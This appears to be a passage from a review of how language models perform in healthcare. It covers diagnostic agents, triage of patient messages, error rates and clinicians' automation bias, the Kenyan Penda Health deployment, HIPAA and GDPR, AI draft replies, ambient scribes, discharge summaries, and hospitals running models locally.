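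Two years later, models did far better on records from the same database. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a system in which a language model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and prescribes treatment inside a copy of a hospital's record software. On 311 cases covering eight diseases, MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions.

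Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested a later version of MIRA with three newer models on 546 admissions. Average accuracy was 86.1% with GPT-OSS-120B, 89.9% with GLM-5 and 91.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. On the four abdominal diseases that Hager and colleagues used, the lowest score for any of the three models was 81.2%. In 2024 the best score on appendicitis, the easiest of the four, was 82.0%. Some diseases remained hard, and no model got more than 53.3% of the pneumonia cases right.

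This isn't an exact replication, because the cases and the software around the models differ. The scores also don't measure how much accuracy the newer models lose by having to request information, although a model that gets 98% of pancreatitis cases right can't be losing much. Ferber and colleagues warn that the records might have been in the model's training data. Even so, the improvement is too large to dismiss, and models' supposed inability to work up a patient is no longer a good explanation of the gap.

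However, information is unusually easy to get from a hospital record, which returns the right blood test whenever the model requests it. MIRA's simulated patient gave answers based on a history that a clinician had already written up, and Ferber and colleagues note that real patients are less orderly.

### Messages from real patients

Newer models still have trouble with patients' own wording. For *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 messages that patients had sent to their care network. The patients were on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians independently judged whether each message described a hazard, and 165 messages did. The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several simpler programs, alone and in combination.

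The researchers had decided in advance that a tool fit to sort messages without a physician should catch at least 80% of the hazards and correctly clear at least 80% of the harmless messages. Nothing they tried met both targets. The best-balanced single tool caught 59.4% of the hazards and correctly cleared 59.2% of the harmless messages. One arrangement caught 93.9% of the hazards, but it sent 878 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician for review, so it would save clinicians little work. The physicians had agreed closely with one another about which messages were hazardous, so the messages must usually have contained enough information for a doctor to judge them.

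Basu and colleagues compared these messages with 41 scenarios scripted by physicians. Colloquialisms appeared in 59.1% of the real messages and 19.5% of the scripted ones. Only 8% of the real messages described a hazard, compared with 66% of the scripted ones, so a program that flagged everything would be right about two thirds of the time on the scripted set and 8% of the time on the real one. The patients who sent the real messages visited emergency departments about four times as often as the average adult on Medicaid, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

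Wording can change a model's advice even when the medical facts stay the same. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) rewrote patients' messages to sound more hesitant or more excitable, or changed the patient's gender. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, changed their advice more than the human readers did. Those readers were medical students, and the models are now old, but the experiment isolates the effect of these changes, which the Medicaid study can't separate from everything else in a real message.

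Models can give bad advice about where to seek care even when the case is well written. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test in which the consumer chatbot ChatGPT Health directed more than half of emergencies to an appointment within a day or two instead of an emergency department. Its advice on borderline cases became less urgent when the case mentioned friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. In the Oxford study, too, the models on their own chose the right course of action only 56% of the time.

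### Models that ask questions

An obvious remedy is for the model to interview the user, as a doctor would. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an old outpatient study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients.

Older models were poor at questioning patients. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and GPT-4o questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The residents solved an average of 29 cases and took about seven turns per case, while GPT-4o solved 17 and took nearly twelve.

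Newer models still have this problem. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model begins with one sentence about the patient and can ask questions or request tests for up to 50 turns. The simulated patient answers briefly and volunteers nothing. Every model was less accurate than when it received the whole case at the start. Models that asked more targeted questions did better, and weaker models nearly caught up with the strongest when the patient was asked the right questions.

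The cases are published, so a model may recognise the full report more easily than the same facts in fragments, which would exaggerate the loss. But the finding about targeted questions is encouraging, because developers can improve how a model asks questions. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that lists possible diagnoses and chooses follow-up questions to tell them apart. Its questions raised diagnostic accuracy by up to 27 percentage points.

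People also seem willing to be questioned. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants brought their own health questions to two chatbots. One asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies and the other in 8.0%, and participants were more satisfied with the one that asked more often. However, their satisfaction is only weak evidence that they made better decisions.

A more serious reason for caution about the simulated results is that simulated users perform differently from real ones. When Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the participants, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with about a third for the humans. They also found different scenarios hard. A chatbot that becomes better at questioning a simulated patient may therefore improve much less with a real one.

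Even perfect questioning by the model might not be enough. Suppose it recovered all 31 points that Raman and colleagues attribute to the task assumptions. If users' decisions still lowered the score by 30 points, users would name a relevant condition 65% of the time, compared with about 46% for the control group. If users instead still reached a correct answer only 53% as often as the model, they would score 50%, hardly better than with a search engine. A model that asked better questions might also make fewer wrong suggestions, which would make it easier for people to choose. Repeating the Oxford trial with a current model that interviews its users would test this directly. Medical training may not solve the problem of choosing either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a model's help did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than physicians without it, and worse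 than the model alone.

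## Model errors and whether clinicians catch them

The hospitals that began using language models in 2023 relied on clinicians to catch the models' mistakes. How much this protects patients depends on how often the models are wrong and how many of their mistakes clinicians correct.

### What models get wrong, and how often

The best-known errors are invented facts, often called hallucinations. In the summer of 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues (*One note in three*, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial AI scribes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and a scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor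 who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that survived checking. The figure was 24.8% excluding invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got right.

Both figures depend heavily on how strict the checking was. AI models proposed errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. When Fox and colleagues relaxed the instructions for a sample of notes, the share of proposed errors that survived rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. People also disagree about errors. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators judged the same 50 possible errors by AI systems. Their agreement was 0.28 on whether there was an error and 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, on a scale where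 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

The most dangerous errors in a model's advice are usually omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists and put them to 20 recent language models and four medical AI tools that look up sources before answering. Following the answers directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The tools that looked up sources did best. Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

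Some advice is wrong only because of where it is given. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, describe a tool in Kenyan clinics that flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Other responses recommended tests the clinics didn't have or drugs that weren't on local lists. These errors were uncommon, and reviewers judged that 99% of responses fitted local guidelines. But clinicians in a parallel study said that such advice made them trust the tool less, which may have led them to ignore good advice too.

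Models are sensitive to wording in doctors' questions as well as in patients' messages. When physicians altered details of the NOHARM cases without changing the right course of action, every model scored lower. In *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings*, Esmaeilzadeh (2025) found critical safety problems in 16.2% of responses to plain requests and 8.9% of responses to prompts with an instruction to consider risks first. With only 15 responses per style of prompt, that difference amounts to about one response, so the NOHARM result is much better evidence.

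### What happened in 1,469 Kenyan visits

For review to work, the clinician has to notice the model's error and then correct it. The share of outputs whose errors survive is

$$\text{surviving errors} = \text{error rate} \times (1 - \text{share corrected})$$

The Kenyan study provides both numbers from actual care. Penda Health, a private company, runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, non-physicians who can diagnose and prescribe independently. From early 2024, clinicians could press a button to send their notes on a patient to GPT-4o and get advice. Agweyu and colleagues had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, comparing the clinician's notes before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes.

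The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians did not act on it in 48 of those visits, but in the other 67 (58%), at least part of it reached the final notes. Those 67 visits were about 4.5% of the total. Follow-up checks found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

The tool was also a check on the clinicians. Reviewers had safety concerns about the clinician's original notes in 547 visits, and in 118 of these the advice led to changes that reduced the risk. The paper's abstract states that the risk was "fully mitigated" in all 118, but the detailed results show that this was true of only 67. (It is a coincidence that 67 appears twice.)

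| | Fully | Partly | Total | Per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice adopted | 25 | 42 | 67 | 46 |
| Existing risk removed | 67 | 51 | 118 | 80 |

The tool's net benefit is uncertain, partly because it depends on how partial cases are counted. Including them on both sides gives a net benefit of 34 visits per 1,000 (80 minus 46). Counting only risks that were fully removed, against all harmful advice adopted, gives zero. Counting every reduction in risk, against only the harmful advice that clinicians fully adopted, gives 63 per 1,000.

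The two counts also measure different things. A minor dosing problem and a missed emergency each count as one, and the same visit could appear in both rows. Some of the harm in the first row was there before the tool was used, and the tool failed to remove it. When the researchers reviewed the advice they had classed as a major safety concern, they found that most of it involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down.

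The study's main limitation was that it had no control group. Clinicians might have corrected some of their notes by the end of the visit even without the tool, and they may have used it more for difficult patients. Agweyu and colleagues left the question of benefit to a randomised trial in Kenya.

They also calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of helpful advice. At least part of this difference can be explained without assuming that clinicians preferred bad advice. Advice that endorses an existing mistake appears in the final notes if the clinician does nothing, whereas advice that corrects a mistake requires the clinician to change something. In 362 visits, the tool gave helpful guidance but the clinician kept to the risky plan.

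### Good advice that doctors don't use

Experiments with written cases had already shown that doctors often fail to benefit from a model's advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians worked through vignettes using their usual resources, either with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

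That trial used a model from the GPT-4 generation, and later trials have found clearer benefits. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, difficult cases to diagnose. Those who saw GPT-5's suggestions listed the correct diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those who didn't. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

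The doctors in the GPT-5 group answered once before seeing the model's suggestion and once after, so the trial shows how the 20-point shortfall arose. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong.

Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. The 69 appear to include answers where GPT-5 was also right, so the chance that a wrong suggestion makes a correct answer wrong is probably higher than 1 in 69.

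The NOHARM study included a similar experiment with 101 American generalist physicians and GPT-5.4. Access to the model improved the physicians' treatment plans, but they often left out valuable recommendations from it and still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding those recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced better results than either the physicians or the model did.

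In these experiments, rejecting good advice hurt doctors' performance more than accepting bad advice did. In a clinic, though, the doctor may have information that the model doesn't, so these results don't show that a model should work without doctors.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in the advice, as Qazi and colleagues did in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each physician diagnosed up to six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

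Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. A physician who ignored a faulty recommendation and reasoned unaided could still score lower than one who received a correct answer.

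*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below what people achieved without help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while the figures for inexperienced readers were 79.7% and 19.8%. The product was not a language model, and the first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust.

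Warnings can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was deliberately wrong in half the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone.

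All of the trials with planted errors used far more wrong advice than a clinician would normally see. In Kenya about one response in 13 was potentially harmful, compared with one in two for the physicians given faulty advice in Pakistan. People who rarely find errors may stop looking for them, so clinicians could catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in these trials. But planted errors may be more convincing than the mistakes a model usually makes.

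### Checking drafts

Replies to patients and clinical notes differ from diagnostic advice because the clinician receives finished text and has to find its errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in drafts and asked physicians to review them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, with similar rates for omissions and factual mistakes. In another experiment, reviewers who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. A clinician checking a scribe's note usually has no transcript open and relies on memory.

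Clinicians find it easier to spot an obvious invention, such as a treatment that never happened, than a slightly wrong dose. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. A single error is too little evidence to estimate how often physicians usually catch them.

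Other errors remain after clinicians edit the text. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited hospital-stay summaries drafted by either a model or a physician. Senior physicians rated the two sets equal in overall quality. The edited model drafts were more complete but contained slightly more invented content, most of it minor.

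A second language model can't yet replace the human reader, at least for omissions. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of an AI checker pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered text. When the error was missing text, which gives a checker nothing to examine, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the best method found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete ones.

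### The error rate without a model

Clinicians make many mistakes when working without a model. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 people a year in the United States. In the emergency department audit, the machine drafts contained six omissions, but physicians writing by hand left out the same items 58% of the time. In Kenya, reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' original notes and 7.8% of the tool's responses. The Kenyan figures aren't a fair comparison, because clinicians may not have finished writing when they asked for advice, but they show why a model can make mistakes and still reduce the total number of errors.

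Whether a model reduces clinicians' errors depends on which cases each gets wrong. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals test this by having clinicians and the model judge the same cases separately. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. Clinicians working without the model would make 95 errors. With the model, they would make only 15 if they could always tell which was right whenever they disagreed.

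Real clinicians would fall between these figures, or do worse. Suppose they accept the model's correction in 48% of the cases where only they are wrong, as in the kidney trial, and adopt its error in 58% of the cases where only it is wrong, as in Kenya. They would correct 38 of their own errors and adopt 35 of the model's, leaving 92 errors instead of 95. If they adopted only 10% of the model's errors, the total would fall to 63. If they adopted more than about 64%, they would make fewer errors without the model. These totals are only an illustration, because the rates come from very different settings, but they show that clinicians can make as many errors with a model as without it, even when the model is more accurate than they are.

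A trial could settle the question for a particular tool by randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without the model, with the model's errors left at their natural rate. Assessors who didn't know which group a case came from would then count the errors in the final decisions and weight them by severity. Scoring the model's unedited output as well would show whether review had removed more errors than it introduced. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* used this three-way design at Kyoto University Hospital, though with only 17 physicians and six simulated patients.

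A model is also a weaker check on a clinician's answer when it has seen that answer first. In a later analysis of 58 cases from a trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. The Kenyan tool always read the clinician's notes first, which may help to explain why so much of its worst advice endorsed existing mistakes.

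## Privacy, record systems and clinicians' time

A model must receive the patient's information before it can write a draft for a clinician to check. In early 2023, the easy way to provide it was to paste the notes into ChatGPT's public website. That sent the patient's details to OpenAI, which in most cases had not signed an agreement with the hospital to protect them.

### What the law requires

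The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds hospitals, doctors and insurers, along with companies that handle identifiable patient data for them. A hospital may keep such data on a company's cloud service only if the two have signed a "business associate agreement", according to the federal health department's guidance, *May a HIPAA covered entity or business associate use a cloud service*. The law firm Hunton explains that the agreement must set out what the company may do with the data and require it to keep the data secure. Oregon Health & Science University agreed to pay $2.7 million after investigators found that it had stored patient data on a Google-based platform without such an agreement, HIPAA Journal reported.

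Some hospitals may have been able to get a contract in early 2023. On 1 March OpenAI announced that it would sign these agreements with some customers and would stop training its models on customers' data unless they opted in, according to the National Law Review. The offer was for organisations that connected their own software to OpenAI's models, so a doctor with a free account on the website still had no agreement, and OpenAI could still use the conversation for training.

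Another option was to remove everything that identified the patient, because HIPAA doesn't cover de-identified data. ABA Health eSource's *Privacy Concerns at the Intersection of Generative AI and Healthcare* (2023) notes that HIPAA's standard for this is generally stricter than those of other privacy laws. One way to meet it is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including dates of treatment and most of the ZIP code. Becker's Hospital Review's *The potential healthcare privacy risks of ChatGPT* reported a warning in July 2023 from Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, and Eric Packel, a privacy lawyer, that this is "harder than it sounds". Identifying details can appear anywhere in a transcript of a consultation, including in small talk.

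The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers anyone who handles personal data, so it applies directly to the technology company as well as the hospital. It prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as providing care under a professional duty of secrecy. A hospital that has another company process the data needs a written contract limiting what the company may do. Sending data outside Europe requires further safeguards, and a hospital planning to process health data on a large scale must first assess the risks in writing. The GDPR usually still covers data in which codes have replaced names, because someone can link the codes to the patients.

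Hospitals had two practical ways to use a language model on identifiable records. They could send the data to a cloud service under contract, which gave them access to the strongest models but required them to trust another company with the data. Or they could run a model on their own machines and keep the data in the hospital, which required suitable hardware, staff to maintain it, and a model whose developer let others download it. OpenAI did not offer GPT-4 for download, so the first American hospitals to use it did so through a cloud service under contract.

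### How a message becomes a draft

The tool that drafts replies to patients runs inside Epic's record software, so the clinician doesn't have to copy anything out of the record. The software filters incoming patient messages before sending them to the model. Stanford's 2023 pilot excluded messages that had attachments, were not in English, or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf.

GPT-3.5 sorted the remaining messages into general questions, test results, medications and paperwork, and each category had its own instructions for GPT-4. The software combined those instructions, the message and the extracts from the record in a single prompt. GPT-4 could use only what was in the prompt, so if the answer was in a two-year-old letter that the last note didn't mention, the draft would be vague or wrong.

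In a one-day sample from UC San Diego in January 2024, drafts took an average of 55 seconds to appear. If there was no draft after four minutes, the physician saw only the message. Otherwise, the physician could edit or ignore the draft before replying.

An example published by Tai-Seale and colleagues shows how much work a drafted reply can leave for the physician. A patient had written about several things, including the dose of a drug, vaccines and a coming trip to Thailand. GPT-4 drafted a reply that offered to prescribe the dose the pharmacy had in stock and promised that the doctor would review the records to see whether more laboratory tests were needed. The physician kept the pleasantries but questioned the dose, which was fairly high and might cause side effects, then reviewed the records and told the patient that no tests seemed necessary. The draft had 160 words and the final reply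 173.

### Results at Stanford and UC San Diego

The Stanford pilot compared 162 clinicians' work during the five weeks they had the drafts to their work in the five weeks before. The UC San Diego pilot had a stronger design. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 25 of their 52 volunteers to get the drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later, and also tracked 70 of the volunteers' colleagues who never got them. Both pilots used the record software's logs to measure how long clinicians spent on each message.

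| | Stanford | UC San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the message | 7 seconds longer (not significant) | 21.8% longer |
| Writing the reply | 5 seconds longer (not significant) | 5.9% shorter (not significant) |
| Length of the reply | Not reported | 17.9% longer |

Neither pilot found that the drafts saved time. Tai-Seale and colleagues designed their study to detect a 20% saving, so it could have missed a smaller one. Within the margin of error, the change in writing time ranged from a 17% decrease to a 6% increase.

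Clinicians at Stanford used an average of a fifth of their draft replies, but that average counts each clinician equally, whether they answered five messages or 200. Of all the drafts, clinicians used about one in seven. In primary care, pharmacists used 44% of their drafts, while physicians and other clinicians who prescribe used 15%.

Stanford's clinicians nevertheless reported a lower burden from the work, with their average score falling from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. Their average score for work exhaustion also fell, from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. These are large changes for a tool that the average clinician used fewer than nine times in five weeks, though some may have taken ideas from a draft and then written their own text, which wouldn't count as use. The survey is weak evidence that the drafts reduced burnout, because the pilot had no control group, only 73 of the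 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and people often report feeling better when they are trying something new.

### How a good draft can save no time

A draft saves time only when the clinician uses it, but reading it takes time whether or not the clinician uses it. The average saving per message is

$$\text{saving} = p\,(w - e) - d$$

where $p$ is the share of drafts the clinician uses, $w$ is the time to write a reply from scratch, $e$ is the time to edit a draft, and $d$ is the extra time spent reading.

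At UC San Diego, physicians in the group that got the drafts first had previously taken a median of 26 seconds to read a message and 70 seconds to reply. A 21.8% increase in reading time is about 6 seconds. If editing a usable draft took 40 seconds instead of 70, and clinicians used 20% of drafts, as at Stanford, the average saving per message would be 0.20 × 30 − 6 = 0 seconds, even if they found every draft they used helpful.

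Better drafts would improve the result, but not by much. If clinicians used half of them, they would save 9 seconds per message, or three minutes on a day with 20 messages. The exact figure is unreliable because the editing time is a guess and the other numbers come from two different hospitals, but drafting can't save much time when the original task takes about a minute. The software could also reduce reading time by hiding drafts for the types of messages for which clinicians rarely use them.

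Drafts also lead clinicians to send longer replies. At UC San Diego, physicians sent replies about 18% longer without spending significantly more time writing them. The longer replies are an improvement if patients wanted the extra text. Some physicians liked the drafts' kinder tone, but others found them "overly nice" or too quick to recommend an appointment. Later pilots had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes low uptake, edits to nearly every draft and inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt the work had become easier.

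### Notes from recorded visits

AI scribes could save doctors more time than tools that help with messages, because doctors spend much more of their day on notes. Most of the information a scribe needs is also in the conversation, so it doesn't have to search old records for it.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. For two months from November 2024, 238 physicians used Nabla's scribe, used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or worked as usual. Compared with the usual-care group, Nabla users reduced their time on notes by 9.5% and DAX users by 1.7%, though the DAX reduction could be due to chance. The margins of error for the two products overlap a lot, so the trial doesn't show that Nabla's is better.

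Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, but the time saving is an average over all visits. If Nabla's whole 9.5% saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it, they spent about 32% less time on those notes (9.5 ÷ 0.295). This is a rough estimate, because physicians may have chosen the visits where a scribe would help most. Users of either product also scored better on measures of burnout. They reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and one patient had a mild adverse event.

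In a smaller trial in Wisconsin, 66 clinicians received an AI scribe made by Abridge, in three randomly assigned waves of 22. Burnout scores and documentation time both fell, the latter by 30 minutes a day, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that covers the same trial, reports a reduction of 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes. UW Health later extended the scribe to about 800 clinicians.

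The largest comparison, published in JAMA in 2026, found a smaller effect. It covered more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes at five American institutions and 6,770 colleagues who didn't. Scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10% reduction, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. They also saw one extra patient every two weeks, but spent no less time on records outside working hours. The 32% of users who used a scribe in more than half of their visits had three times the reduction in documentation time. Clinicians were not assigned to groups at random, however, so these heavy users may simply have been the people whom the scribe suited best.

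Scribes probably save some time, but the evidence is less settled than their popularity suggests. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the certainty of the time saving as low, and its combined estimate is compatible with anything from a large saving to a moderate loss. The effect on burnout may also have little to do with the time saved. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the JAMA study, thinks that saving is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Doctors may find it less tiring to look at the patient than to type throughout the visit. They also knew whether they had a scribe, which can influence how they answer a survey about wellbeing.

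### Discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for the patient and their family doctor, covering the diagnosis, the treatment and what should happen next. Writing one can take 15 to 30 minutes, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, so $w$ in the formula above is many times larger than for a reply to a patient.

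The largest recent comparison, from London, is *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,294 past hospital stays. Twelve doctors who regularly write such summaries reviewed the clinician's original summary for about half the stays and a draft by GPT-4o mini for the rest, without knowing which were which. According to Imperial College London, they would have signed off 92% of the model's drafts and 70% of the clinicians' summaries with no more than minor changes.

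The reviewers also rated how much harm missing or wrong information could cause. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that 26.2% of the model's drafts scored 3 or higher for potential harm, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For the section on what should happen after discharge, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. About a quarter of the model's drafts therefore still raised some concern about safety.

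No patient went home with one of these drafts, although the study is often called a trial. The clinicians' summaries are a realistic comparison because clinicians wrote them during ordinary, busy shifts in 2022 and 2023. But the reviewers judged the documents afterwards, and a tired doctor at the end of a shift may check a draft less carefully. The study also can't show how long that checking would take. The median stay was only three days, and long, complicated stays are harder to summarise.

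A Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, found less of an advantage for the model. Blinded clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries, one written by a physician and the other by a model connected to the hospital's record software. The model's versions were more concise and equally correct, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. The two studies' results probably differ partly because the London doctors' summaries left more room for improvement. Nearly a third of them needed more than minor changes, whereas the Dutch physicians' summaries had a median score of 5 out of 5 for both completeness and correctness.

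Stanford tested draft discharge summaries in actual care, giving eleven hospital physicians drafts from a tool built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks. The physicians could edit or ignore them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports lower burnout and modest time savings, though with so few physicians this is only an early indication. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, which used simulated cases at Kyoto University Hospital, supports keeping a clinician involved. Clinicians who edited a model's drafts produced the best-rated documents, and the unedited drafts scored lowest on most measures.

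### Models on the hospital's own machines

In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, the London researchers Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version of their system, which they tested on 52 hospital stays and designed to keep patient data inside a controlled environment. A university hospital in Belgium went further and ran the whole model on its own computers.

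*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes the Belgian assistant, which works inside the hospital's Epic software. It uses Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. When a clinician asks a question, the system finds relevant passages in the patient's record, the hospital's documents and the medical literature, and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The data stay on the hospital's network, so Alibaba never receives them.

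In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with the assistant, and 64% of them used it daily. They mostly asked it to summarise records, find information or draft notes. The hospital then made it available to all staff, and over five months 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations. The average fell from about 17 conversations per person per month in the pilot to about 3. The true fall was likely smaller, because pilots attract enthusiasts and some of the later users probably joined partway through the five months. Even so, a hospital that budgeted for staff time savings based on its pilot would have greatly overestimated them.

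Users also sent less feedback once the assistant became routine. Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring, because they can't rely on users to report problems.

Chinese hospitals took the same technical route on a much larger scale. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download and run. Within months, hundreds of hospitals had announced that they had installed a DeepSeek model, for uses ranging from paperwork to suggesting diagnoses. These counts come largely from announcements, which may not reflect how many doctors use the models. Hospitals paid no licence fee and could keep records on their own networks, but running a model locally doesn't make its medical advice more accurate.

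### Doctors' own use

In 2023 many doctors were using ChatGPT without waiting for their hospital to choose a product. They used it to organise notes, produce medical records and write to insurers, according to USC Price School's *Why doctors using ChatGPT are unknowingly violating HIPAA*. Hospitals had little way of knowing how often this happened or whether doctors had removed patients' identifying details first.

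Companies then built products for individual clinicians. OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions, had 355 monthly active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The users in the study were American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who submitted 270 million queries. Of these queries, 51.9% were about clinical decisions, especially treatment, and 13.9% were about diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their specialty.

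OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Clinicians on 22 April 2026. It supports medical research and documentation, and it is free to American physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists once OpenAI has verified them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* reported that OpenAI's physician advisers reviewed 6,924 conversations before the launch and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate, which leaves about 28 that they did not. The error rate is low, but across OpenEvidence's 270 million queries it would mean about a million such answers. The figure also comes from the company's own advisers, who judged the answers without measuring what happened to patients.

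Verifying that a user is a clinician doesn't by itself create an agreement between OpenAI and the hospital, so a doctor who wants to enter identifiable records still has to find out whether one exists.

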